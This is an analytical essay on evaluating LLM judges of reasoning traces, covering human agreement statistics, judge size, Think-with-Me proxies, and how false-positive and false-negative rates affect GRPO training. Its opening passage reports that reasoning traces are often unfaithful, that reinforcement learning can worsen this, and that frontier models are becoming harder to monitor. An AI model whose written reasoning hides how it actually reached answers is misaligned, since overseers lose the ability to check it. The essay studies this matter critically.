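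On the benchmark's 7,186 problems in seven areas, 49.7% of the outputs failed, most often in mathematics and code. After accounting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers found no significant link between accuracy and passing this test. Comparisons within model families suggested that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful even when accuracy does not fall.

This doesn't mean that half of all ordinary traces are made up. Many of the failures involved text that the model hadn't written, and a model that silently ignores a planted mistake may be giving its user the right answer. But the problem may be growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

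If the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer, step labels lose much of their value, whether they come from people or from a proxy. This problem affects checks on the final product less. The answer that the bakery fills 11 bags is correct however the model reached it, and a valid Lean proof remains valid even if the model found it another way.

### When people's verdict is what the developer wants

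Defenders of human agreement can accept all this about arithmetic and still reject correctness as a general standard. If an explanation confuses the people it is meant for, it is unclear, and no answer key could show otherwise. Whether a detail is relevant, or whether a cautious answer is better than a bold one, also depends on the readers.

Correct answers alone may not be much use to a reader either. When Wen's team rewarded only correctness on the passage questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure. Xu argues that moves in chess or Go matter only as a way to win, whereas people read what a language model writes, so the text matters in itself.

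For questions like these, agreement with people is the right measure of a judge, though people don't have to supply every label. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, people liked summaries from models trained on AI feedback as much as those from models trained on human feedback.

Some step labels depend on both correctness and human agreement. The division in step 4 of the bakery trace is factually correct, but people have to choose the labelling convention before any judge can apply it.

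## Do judges agree with people about reasoning?

The three positions differ first on how closely judges agree with people about reasoning, because the best evidence for replacing people comes from chat and summaries rather than reasoning. In several studies from 2026, people and a judge labelled the same reasoning, and the judge usually came close to the human level. In most of these studies, though, the raters could settle the question by checking something they were given, such as the wording of the trace or the correct answer.

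### Five recent comparisons

Some questions about a trace require only careful reading. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave models maths problems, most with missing or contradictory information, to see whether each trace attempted a solution or declared the problem unsolvable. One problem was to count the license plates that start with two different letters that must also be the same. A model calculated 1,170, and the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, labelled the trace "solved". That label was right because the judge's instructions were to ignore whether the answer was correct.

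Two of the paper's authors labelled 100 traces using the judge's prompt. Cohen's kappa was 0.96 between the two authors and 0.94 between the judge and each author, a difference that may come from a single trace. A developer could use this judge with some confidence to measure how often a model attempts impossible problems, but the agreement is not evidence that the judge would notice a subtraction error.

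For RFEval, a benchmark that plants flawed reasoning in a trace, Han and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 and eight graduate students which answer each part of a model's output supported, and whether that part explicitly pointed out the planted flaw. On the first question, agreement (kappa) was 0.921 both between people and between o3 and people. On the second, it was 0.700 between people and 0.703 between o3 and people. The students could see the correct answer and the planted text, so they didn't have to find an error unaided.

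Legal reasoning is harder to compare. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked which of two legal traces was more helpful and which was more factually correct, with ties allowed. Three people with legal training compared traces for 500 queries, and their agreement was 0.615 (Krippendorff's alpha). The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was given the correct answer and a reference trace. It matched the annotators' combined label 84% of the time (kappa 0.756).

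*Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also gave its judge a reference. The target models answered questions about medical images, and each sentence of their reasoning counted as a step. A step was valid if it fitted a reference explanation or helped to reach the correct answer. GPT-5-mini and a medical student agreed on 84.8% of 355 steps (kappa 0.709). The study had only one human rater, so it can't show how often two people would have agreed.

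The last comparison uses finished arguments instead of traces, but the question is a general one, like those developers often put to judges. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, asked 288 people to choose the better of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Any two people agreed only 56% of the time, and alpha was 0.118. GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 72% of the 50 pairs.

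| Study | Question | Items | Human raters | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiros and colleagues | Does the trace try to solve the problem or call it unsolvable? | 100 traces | 2 authors | κ = 0.96 | κ = 0.94 |
| Han and colleagues | Which answer does this part support? | 1,035 decisions across both questions | 8 graduate students | κ = 0.921 | κ = 0.921 |
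| Han and colleagues | Does this part point out the planted flaw? | (as above) | (as above) | κ = 0.700 | κ = 0.703 |
| Hu and colleagues | Which legal trace is more helpful, and which more factual? | 500 queries | 3 people with legal training | α = 0.615 | κ = 0.756 with the combined label |
| Jung and colleagues | Is this step of medical reasoning valid? | 355 steps | 1 medical student | not measured | κ = 0.709 |
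| Bamberger and colleagues | Which argument is better? | 50 pairs | 288 participants | α = 0.118 | 72% match with the majority |

The last two columns are directly comparable only for the first two studies. In the legal study, 0.615 measures how well individual annotators agree with each other, while 0.756 measures how well the judge agrees with their combined label, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a typical annotator would match the combined label about 87% of the time, slightly more than the judge's 84%, though each annotator's own vote helped form that label. The judge was probably about as good as one more annotator.

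The judge's low alpha in the persuasion study mostly reflects how little people agree about persuasion. If two people agree 56% of the time, the average person can side with the majority on at most about 67% of pairs. The judge sided with the majority on 72%, which is at least as good, although with 50 pairs the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Bamberger and colleagues also ran the alternative annotator test, which gave an 84% chance that the judge did at least as well as a randomly chosen person.

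### Narrow and broad questions

The table suggests that agreement is high on narrow questions and low on questions about general quality, as one would expect. Everyone can see that the bakery trace ends in 16 bags, but when asked whether it is good reasoning, one rater may reward its clear method while another fails it for the wrong answer.

*PRO-Step* offers the neatest test, since it used the same raters and the same instructions for different kinds of steps. But both raters were models, so it says nothing directly about agreement with people. *PRO-Step* compared labels from QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 on 500 steps by a model that answers questions by searching for documents. The overall kappa of 0.61 hides a wide range:

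| Type of step | Steps | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Searching | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Thinking | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The two models agreed on thinking steps barely more often than chance. The paper attributes this to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds useful information. With only 50 such steps, the true kappa could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.40, but even 0.40 is below the kappa for searches.

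This result is worrying for anyone who wants to use a judge on reasoning traces, which consist mostly of thinking steps. QwQ-32B had the correct answer when it labelled the steps, which helps far more with labelling an answer than with labelling a thought that leads to it. The research team's audit doesn't show whether people would have agreed with each other any better on thinking steps, because it doesn't separate the types of steps.

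Other results fit the pattern less well. In RFEval, kappa fell from 0.92 on the first question to 0.70 on the second, mostly because "no" was a much more common answer than "yes" on the second question, rather than because that question was harder. People and o3 gave the same label 95.2% of the time on the first question and 93.8% on the second. Few parts of an output point out the planted flaw, so two raters will often agree by both answering "no". Based on the published figures, chance alone would produce about 79% agreement on the second question, compared with 39% on the first.

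Han and colleagues report a more extreme case from building the benchmark. Pairs of students checked whether planted passages were suitable test material: misleading, coherent, and with a flaw subtle enough to be believable. They agreed on 85.5% of the passages, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.205 because about 90% of their verdicts were "yes". On the logic passages, they agreed on nine out of ten, but kappa was slightly below zero.

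The students agreed on all ten legal passages, but on only seven of ten in mathematics and five of ten in programming. GPT-5 had already screened the passages, yet the students rejected them in 7 of their 20 verdicts on programming. Ten passages per subject is very few, but the students disagreed most in the two subjects where answers are easiest to check. A program either works or doesn't, but how obvious a bug in its reasoning is depends on the reader.

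The legal comparison also doesn't fit the pattern well, since "more helpful" is a broad question and agreement was still fairly high. The reference trace probably helped the judge, and the pairs may have been easier to judge. Half of them compared Hu's trained model with the model it started from, while Bamberger's arguments all came from the same system. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 also agreed with people far more often when one model was much better than the other. An agreement figure for pairs means little unless the researchers also report how different the two outputs were.

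Asking a narrower question doesn't always improve agreement either. Jung and colleagues also had the student and GPT-5-mini grade 600 final answers as right or wrong. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.713, almost the same as for the reasoning steps.

The breadth of a question therefore seems to matter less than whether raters have a shared way to settle it. They can read a trace to see which answer it supports, and they can use a reference to check whether a diagnosis is right. But they can't use either to decide how much weight to give a clear explanation that ends in a mistake.

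### What a reference answer changes

A judge without a reference answer has to know the answer or work it out. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) tested how much this matters by comparing how well judges graded responses to a question with whether they could answer it themselves. The study collected human verdicts on whether 1,200 model responses were correct, including responses to a new set of difficult business and finance questions.

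A judge's ability to answer questions was closely linked to its ability to judge responses to them. A judge could agree well with people overall and still do badly on the questions it couldn't answer. The link isn't absolute, because a judge can sometimes spot a wrong response without knowing the right one, and GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to maths problems that it could solve. But an average over easy and hard questions can hide the failures that a developer needs to know about, so evaluations should report agreement separately for the questions the judge gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

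Krumdick's team recommends giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person. For this task, the quality of the reference mattered more than the choice of judge. A small Qwen model (7 billion parameters) with good references agreed with people more than GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

This suggests that people could help with less work than labelling every trace. If a developer samples eight ten-step traces for one problem, a person could write one solution for the judge to use on all of them, instead of labelling 80 steps. The work saved grows with the number of traces, and reinforcement learning produces a lot of them.

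However, a reference can mislead a judge when the trace takes a different route. If the bakery's reference solution subtracts the morning's sales and then the afternoon's, a judge that compares steps too literally may reject a trace that adds the sales together. Jung and colleagues tried to avoid this by also accepting steps that helped to reach the correct answer another way. The judge and the student agreed slightly less on this criterion (kappa 0.668) than on whether a step fitted the reference (0.714). The difference is small for a sample of this size, but recognising an alternative route requires more judgement.

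The legal and medical judges and QwQ-32B all had a reference, so their high figures in the table are good evidence for a judge that grades reasoning against a known answer. They are much weaker evidence for a proxy such as the one in Think-with-Me, which has to comment on an unfinished trace without a reference.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Researchers sometimes treat agreement among several judges as a substitute for agreement with people. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows that this can fail badly. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, with one story in each pair by a reasoning model and the other by a model without reasoning training. The judge combined five setups of Llama and Qwen models, which scored the stories for qualities such as empathy and authenticity.

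The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while people gave those stories only 55.2% of their votes. The judge's bias toward reasoning models appeared in all five setups and was partly related to sentence length. The judge and people differed most on the two DeepSeek models, where the reasoning model won 95% of the judge's comparisons but got 42.9% of the human votes.

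People hardly agreed with each other either (alpha = 0.070). Individual students chose the reasoning model between 37% and 80% of the time, so no judge could have matched all of them. But this judge favored the reasoning models so heavily that it could have agreed with at most 57% of the individual votes, with a kappa of at most about 0.04. From the judge's results alone, the reasoning models would seem to have clearly won, but the students were divided.

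The judge had done well in an earlier check on older stories, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.644 with people's average ratings. Those stories varied more in how good they were, which made them easier to rank. The researchers had also used them to pick the best setup for each quality, so the 0.644 is probably somewhat too high.

This result shows that five setups can share a preference that readers don't. Using models from different companies reduces the risk of a shared bias but doesn't remove it, as the Llama and Qwen setups had the same one. Stories have no correct answer, though, so the result doesn't prove that judges share blind spots about arithmetic.

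Disagreement between judges may be more informative. In an October 2026 study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, people also agreed less on the items that divided the judges, with Fleiss' kappa falling from 0.79 to 0.46.

Some schemes, such as the one used to build the audio benchmark, send disputed traces to people. The judges in these schemes do pick out difficult cases, but a single person's label is least reliable on those cases, so each disputed trace needs several human raters.

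### What would settle the question

Most of these validations were small additions to papers about something else, and they have similar weaknesses. The samples are small, and sometimes the items in them aren't independent. Jung's 355 steps, for example, come from only 100 answers. If the steps were independent, the 95% confidence interval for kappa would run from about 0.64 to 0.78, but since they aren't, the real interval is probably wider.

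The choice of raters is also a problem. In the study of unsolvable problems, the raters were two of the authors, and the *PRO-Step* team did its own audit. People who wrote the instructions know what they meant, so they are likely to agree with each other more than outsiders would. They may also agree more with a judge that follows those instructions. Researchers can inflate agreement further by adjusting a prompt until the judge does well and then reporting the result on the same items, much as the story researchers did when they chose their setups.

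The biggest gap is that none of the five studies had people and a judge independently decide, without a reference, whether each step of an unfamiliar solution was correct. A proxy would have to do this on new problems.

To settle whether judges agree with people about reasoning, a study would need about 800 traces, enough to measure a kappa near 0.70 to within about 0.05 if the two labels are equally common. At least three qualified people who did not help write the instructions would label every trace. Judges from several companies would label the same traces using prompts fixed beforehand, once with a reference and once without. All the raters would answer both narrow questions, such as where the first error is, and broad ones, such as which of two traces is better. If the narrow and broad questions covered different traces, the researchers could not separate the effect of the question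 from the effect of the traces.

The judges would also solve each problem themselves, to show whether they agree with people much less on the problems they get wrong. Finally, separate experts with reference solutions and no time limit would decide which labels were correct, because agreement alone can't show who was right.

At the pace of the Hard2Verify annotators, annotating 800 olympiad solutions for such a study would take around 2,000 hours. A quicker start would be to release every annotator's labels from existing benchmarks, including those for discarded items. The separate labels from ProcessBench, for example, would show how often two careful readers find the same first error. Those annotators had reference solutions, though, so a comparison with judges that had none would favour the people.

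## Do larger judges agree more, and do they make the target model more accurate?

A developer choosing a proxy could have several candidates and a person label the same traces, calculate each candidate's kappa with the person, and pick the candidate with the highest. This is far cheaper than training a target model with every candidate, but it works only if agreement with people predicts how much the target model improves. The most direct evidence that it does comes from Wang and colleagues, whose Think-with-Me system lets a person or a proxy comment on a trace while the target model is still writing it. In their tests, larger proxies agreed more with people and helped the target model get more answers right. Other studies found that the judge's size made little difference, and in one of them the judge that agreed most with the study's reference labels trained the worst model.

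### The three proxies in Think-with-Me

The target model is a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When it pauses at a word such as "wait", the proxy judges whether the trace so far is rational and whether it is complete. If the trace is irrational, the proxy also adds advice.

In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues found that continuing to reason after a word like "wait" raised accuracy if the trace had not yet reached the right answer, but lowered it if it had. A proxy can therefore do harm by missing an error or by failing to tell the target model that it has finished.

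During GRPO training on MATH problems, a trace received one point for a correct answer and one for the right format, and gained or lost up to half a point for its length. The proxy only gave hints. Its verdicts did not count toward the reward, and an answer key was used to check whether the hints had worked.

The comparison covers two Qwen2.5 models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, MATH500 and AIME 2024 contain competition math problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

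| Proxy | Fleiss' kappa with a person | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.45 | 93.33% | 87.20% | 63.33% | 29.14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.51 | 95.80% | 90.60% | 73.85% | 34.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68 | 96.67% | 92.67% | 76.56% | 40.57% |

To measure agreement, Wang and colleagues ran the system on 90 MATH500 problems. At each pause, a person and the proxy both gave feedback, but only the proxy's feedback went into the trace. The three proxies ranked in the same order by kappa as by accuracy on every benchmark. The researchers conclude that larger, more capable models stand in more reliably for human feedback, and that the target model performs better as a result.

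### Does agreement explain the gains?

With only three proxies, kappa would rank them in the right order one time in six even if it had nothing to do with accuracy. The extra benchmarks add little evidence, because the researchers measured kappa only on MATH500 and reused the same three values for the others. Kimi K2 also differs from the Qwen models in more than size. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token, so by that measure it is no larger than the smallest proxy.

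The accuracy gains don't follow kappa closely either. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose 10.5 points as kappa went from 0.45 to 0.51, but only 2.7 points, less than one problem out of 30, as kappa went from 0.51 to 0.68. On LiveCodeBench, each of these increases in kappa came with a gain of ten problems out of 175.

The first change in kappa may be due to chance. The 72-billion-parameter proxy commented 2.63 times per MATH500 problem on average, so 90 problems would yield about 240 pairs of verdicts. If chance agreement were 40%, each kappa would have a margin of error of about ±0.1, and a larger one after accounting for verdicts that come from the same problem.

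Each proxy also steered the traces used to compare it with a person, so the three kappas come from different sets of traces. Good feedback may lead to cleaner traces, which are easier to agree about. MATH500 traces averaged 763 tokens with Kimi K2 and 1,178 with the smallest proxy. Better reasoning may therefore have raised kappa, rather than higher agreement leading to better reasoning.

The study's own test with people is a stronger reason for doubt. If agreement with people made feedback useful, feedback from people should be the best. Five graduate students in computer science replaced the proxy on samples of 90, which for AIME meant three attempts at each of the 30 problems.

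| Benchmark | Feedback from Qwen2.5-72B | Feedback from people |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.44% | 95.56% |
| MATH500 | 92.23% | 90.00% |
| AIME 2024 | 65.56% | 61.62% |
| AIME 2025 | 55.56% | 61.11% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 66.67% | 64.44% |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.67% | 34.44% |

The proxy did better on four benchmarks and people on two. On the AIME sets, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so even the largest gap could easily be due to chance. A proxy whose kappa with people was only 0.51 seems to have helped about as much as people did.

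People may have judged the traces more accurately than the proxy but helped the target model less because they wrote less. They wrote 47 tokens of comments per AIME 2024 problem, while the proxy wrote 389. The target model had probably also learned to use comments in the proxy's style. Wang and colleagues point to the limits of individual knowledge, and computer science students can't be experts in every subject that GPQA covers.

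Kappa also doesn't measure the quality of the advice that comes with a verdict. In one published example, the problem is to find the value of 1 raised to an enormous power. The target model treats the size of the exponent as a difficulty, and the proxy's feedback is to focus on the fact that 1 to any power is 1, which is practically the solution. If a second proxy gave all the same verdicts but only vague suggestions to try again, the two would still have a perfect kappa.

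An ablation suggests that the content of the feedback matters. When the proxy could report only whether a trace was complete, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.85% to 44.06%. The restriction removed both the advice and the verdict on rationality, so we can't tell which loss lowered accuracy more.

Qwen2.5-72B, the proxy, solved only 16.67% of the AIME 2024 problems by itself, while the target model solved 40% without help, so the proxy's feedback can't have helped only by supplying answers. Some of the benefit must have come from indicating when the target model should stop or start again. Kimi K2 is much better at math, so its advice could be better even on traces where it gave the same verdict as Qwen2.5-72B.

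In another experiment in the same paper, feedback from a larger model did not consistently help. The experiment used Self-Refine, an older method in which a model finishes an answer, receives comments and revises it. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.90% on MATH500 with its own comments and 87.00% with comments from Qwen2.5-72B. It also scored slightly higher on GPQA with its own comments, but much lower on LiveCodeBench, at 19.19% compared with 29.63% with the larger model's comments.

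### Better training or better help?

It isn't clear from the paper whether Wang and colleagues retrained the target model for each proxy. If they trained it once and then swapped proxies, the results show how much each proxy helps while the model is in use, but not whether a model learns more from a better judge.

If the team did retrain it each time, some of the differences may come from training, which seems sensitive to its settings. Halving the weight of any one of the reward's three parts cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.85% to between 42% and 46%. Because accuracy can change this much, a gap of three or even ten points between two training runs is weak evidence about the proxies.

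The paper's tables are also inconsistent. With the 72-billion-parameter proxy, the average trace on AIME 2024 has 1,182.50 tokens in some tables and 1,998.20 in others, and accuracy on GPQA is 65.22% in the main results but 29.90% in a comparison of places to pause. On AIME 2025, accuracy with the same proxy is 71.43% in the main results and 55.56% in the test with people, although that contest has only 30 problems. The human score of 61.62% on AIME 2024 does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 90. The overall trend may still be right, but differences of a few points are weak evidence.

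### Agreement usually rises with size

The evidence that larger judges agree more with people is stronger than the evidence that this makes the target model more accurate. In the RLAIF experiments, too, larger judges agreed more with people about summaries.

A small study of exam marking gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano mark answers to 37 questions that a tutor had already marked. GPT-5's agreement with the tutor, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.64, and GPT-5 nano's was lower. On another measure, based on how close each model's marks were to the tutor's, the two models did about equally well. The tutor had worked under time pressure and made a few mistakes, so a perfect marker would not have matched every mark.

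A more capable judge doesn't always agree more with people. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with human verdicts on 100 decisions about whether a response met a given criterion. Claude Sonnet 4 had a kappa of 0.70, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, had 0.59. The newer model was stricter, rejecting 18 responses that people accepted and accepting only one that they rejected. With 100 decisions, the gap between the two kappas is uncertain, but a judge's kappa can depend on its strictness as well as its ability. The annotators could see the judges' existing labels and reasoning, which may have raised all the figures.

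### When small judges were enough

Tao and Li (2024) found early evidence against the importance of size in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They fine-tuned a tiny model, with 125 million parameters, on part of a dataset of human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. The tiny model then labelled the rest, and they trained larger models on its labels. These larger models did about as well as models trained on the human labels for the same pairs, and sometimes better.

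They also varied the labeller. A 1.3-billion-parameter target model turned out nearly the same whether its labels came from the tiny model, a 1.3-billion-parameter model or an 8-billion-parameter one. In some cases the tiny labeller did better than GPT-4. However, the three smaller labellers had all learned from human preferences in the same dataset, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. GPT-4's disadvantage therefore shows the value of fine-tuning on the task, but is little evidence about the effect of size.

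This study is weak evidence about reasoning. Its data consisted of conversations and summaries, and a reward model scored most of the results. When the tiny labeller disagreed with the human label, its choice was the better one nearly half the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close in quality. For those pairs, it matters little which reply the labeller prefers.

*QUBRIC* provides newer evidence from tasks that require more reasoning. It trains models with rubrics, lists of criteria written for a single question. A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted share of the criteria met. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the judge, and tested each version on difficult prompts, creative writing and a Chinese benchmark of legal reasoning.

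| Judge used in training | Difficult prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The model trained by the smallest judge scored highest on two of the three tests, and the models trained by all three judges scored within two points of each other. Sonnet 4.6 also scored the finished models and might have favoured the one it had trained, but that model never scored highest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge's general ability matters less than whether it can apply the rubric reliably and separate good responses from bad ones.

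Their rubrics make this easier by including the knowledge that the judge needs. For example, one criterion requires a response to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, so the judge only has to check whether that explanation is there. If the criterion asked for "a scientifically accurate explanation", the judge would have to know the science. On the bakery problem, "finds that 22 rolls are left" would be easier to judge than "subtracts correctly".

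The small judge still relied on the larger model's knowledge, because Qwen3-235B wrote the rubrics for all three versions. The small judge was also missing from the comparison with human verdicts, so we don't know whether it agreed with people as much as the larger judges did.

### More agreement, worse results

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking counterexample. The researchers give a small model a science question, a response and one criterion, then read the numbers it computes internally at the last token instead of having it write a verdict. A simple classifier, called a probe, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the response meets the criterion.

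The team trained the probes on GPT-4o's labels for 500 responses, which cost about $2.43. They then trained copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using judges of various sizes, and GPT-4o scored the results against the rubrics. Agreement in the table is an F1 score, from 0 to 1, against GPT-4o's labels on a separate test set.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Score of the trained model |
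|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Larger probes agreed more with GPT-4o, but the target model was most accurate when trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed most with GPT-4o but produced the least accurate model, so a developer who chose a judge by agreement would have chosen the worst one for training.

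Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly full marks to too many responses. GRPO learns from the differences between the scores of responses to the same question. If four responses earn 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, those differences may be mostly noise, even when each score is close to the right one. A less accurate judge that spreads its scores out can be more useful. This explanation fits the reward patterns they observed, but they didn't test it, for example by rescaling the larger probes' scores.

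The best probe also beat the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts, 0.643 to 0.594, and took 2.3 hours to judge instead of 25. The comparison favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o also scored the finished models.

Two checks suggest that the 1.7-billion-parameter probe did more than train the target model to produce responses that GPT-4o favors. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's on 72 of 100 questions. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions also rose from 33.5% before training to 38.8% after. The team did not report these checks for the models trained by the other judges, so the checks don't confirm the ranking in the table.

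This study barely uses labels from people, so it tests whether agreement with a chosen reference predicts the quality of training, and in this case it didn't.

### A larger reward model in Nemotron-Cascade

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that larger judges make the target model more accurate. It describes how Nvidia trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in stages, with a reward model scoring general responses before the stages for mathematics and code. A reward model with 72 billion parameters reportedly led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than one with 7 billion.

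That is about one problem in 30, though the difference means more than it sounds because it is averaged over many attempts. The larger reward model may not have been any better at checking the mathematics. Nemotron-Cascade found that this early stage improved reasoning by making responses better overall, and in particular less wordy. A larger reward model could therefore help a model use its limited space well without catching any more subtraction errors.

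### Why size matters in some studies and not in others

The most likely explanation is that size matters much more when the judge has to work out more for itself. A proxy in Think-with-Me has to find mistakes without a reference answer, while a judge in *QUBRIC* can rely on the rubric.

The Think-with-Me results fit this only partly. Replacing the smallest proxy with Kimi K2 raised the target model's accuracy by 3.3 points on grade-school problems and 13.2 points on AIME 2024. But the target model made few mistakes on the grade-school problems to begin with. The change removed half of its errors there, about a third on AIME 2024, and only a sixth on LiveCodeBench. So whether size matters more on hard problems depends on whether we measure the gain in accuracy points or as a share of errors removed.

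Fine-tuning can also make up for size. The 125-million-parameter labeller had learned from thousands of human preferences, and the probes from GPT-4o's labels. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the study by Xie and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.835 with a probe, but only 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts. Prompting alone didn't bring out an ability the model already had. For example, one question asked for the main process that releases energy in stars, and a criterion required an explanation of how fusion turns mass into energy. The response mentioned fusion but didn't explain this. The prompted model accepted the response, while the probe rejected it.

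Finally, the studies used judges for different tasks. A judge that provides a reward for GRPO only has to rank better responses above worse ones for the same question, while a judge that guides a model during its reasoning also has to give useful advice. All the studies in which small judges did well used them for labels or scores. Think-with-Me used judges for advice, which probably depends more on the judge's own knowledge.

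### Separating agreement from ability

No study has varied a judge's agreement with people while holding its ability constant, so we can't tell whether agreement or ability improves the target model. Researchers could test this with Think-with-Me, because each comment consists of a verdict and advice, which can come from different models.

A controlled experiment would start with a small and a large judge from the same family. Both would label a fixed set of traces that neither had steered, along with several people, which would give comparable kappas. The 800 traces needed to measure agreement about reasoning would do for this. The researchers would then train copies of the target model with each of four combinations:

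| | Advice from the small judge | Advice from the large judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts from the small judge** | both small | weaker verdicts, better advice |
| **Verdicts from the large judge** | better verdicts, weaker advice | both large |

In the mixed versions, one judge would see the other's verdict and write advice to go with it. If agreement drives accuracy, the copies with the large judge's verdicts should do best, whichever judge writes the advice. If the large judge's knowledge of mathematics matters more, its advice should help even alongside the small judge's verdicts. The advice would sometimes have to justify a wrong verdict, so the researchers should also report results separately for traces on which the two judges agreed.

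Each combination would need several training runs, because a single run could do well by chance. The researchers would test every finished model without a proxy, with the feedback it had in training, and with the feedback from the other combinations. The first test would show what the model had learned, and the others would show how much it depended on feedback. Repeating the experiment with a reference solution for the judges would show whether judge size still matters when they no longer have to find the answer.

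The test set would have to be much larger than a single contest. If two versions of the model differ on a fifth of the problems, with one right and the other wrong, the researchers would need about 1,700 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

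## How labelling errors affect the accuracy of the trained model

Kappa is a single number, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake a judge can make, which can affect training differently. The false positive rate is the share of wrong traces that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct traces that it rejects. If the errors are random, with the same two rates for every trace, those rates are enough to predict how the errors affect training with GRPO, a method that compares several traces written for the same problem.

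### From error rates to the training signal

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct traces and 20% of wrong ones, and each accepted trace earns a reward of 1.

1. A correct trace earns 0.9 on average, which is 1 minus the false negative rate.
2. A wrong trace earns 0.2 on average, which is the false positive rate.
3. The expected difference, called J, is therefore

   J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

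The difference in expected reward between correct and wrong traces is J, which is 0.70 for this judge and 1 for a perfect judge. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from every trace's reward, which leaves this difference unchanged. It then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group, the expected difference in advantage between correct and wrong traces is therefore J/σ, where σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)) and *q* is the share of traces that the judge accepts.

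Statisticians call J Youden's index and have long used it to evaluate diagnostic tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used it to predict the course of training. Let *p* be the probability that the target model writes a wrong trace for a given problem. In the simplest version of their model, *p* changes over time as

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (J/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is the learning rate. Learning is slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong, because there is little to compare.

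If J is above zero, correct traces receive higher rewards on average, so training improves the model. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and accuracy only drifts. If J is below zero, wrong traces receive higher rewards on average, so training makes the model worse.

The equation also implies that, as long as J is above zero, errors slow learning but don't change the final result. At a J of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as long as with a perfect judge. This assumes that the errors are random, that training can continue indefinitely, that the model sometimes gets the problem right to begin with, and that there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, which many developers use, the model ends up producing a mixture of correct and wrong traces, with more wrong ones when J is lower.

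### Why kappa and J differ

The judge in the example has a J of 0.70 on any set of traces, but its kappa depends on the share of traces that are correct. If 90 out of 100 traces are correct, the judge accepts 81 of them and 2 of the 10 incorrect ones, so its verdict is right on 89 traces. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.764, so Cohen's kappa with the true labels is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. If half the traces are correct, the same judge has a kappa of 0.70.

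| Share of traces that are correct | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | J | Advantage gap, as a share of a perfect judge's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 47% |
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 90% | 89% | 0.53 | 0.70 | 56% |

A developer who tested this judge on easy, medium and hard problems might conclude that it was good only at the medium ones. Each of the three proxies in Think-with-Me saw different traces, so the mix of sound and flawed traces may also explain part of the difference in kappa between them.

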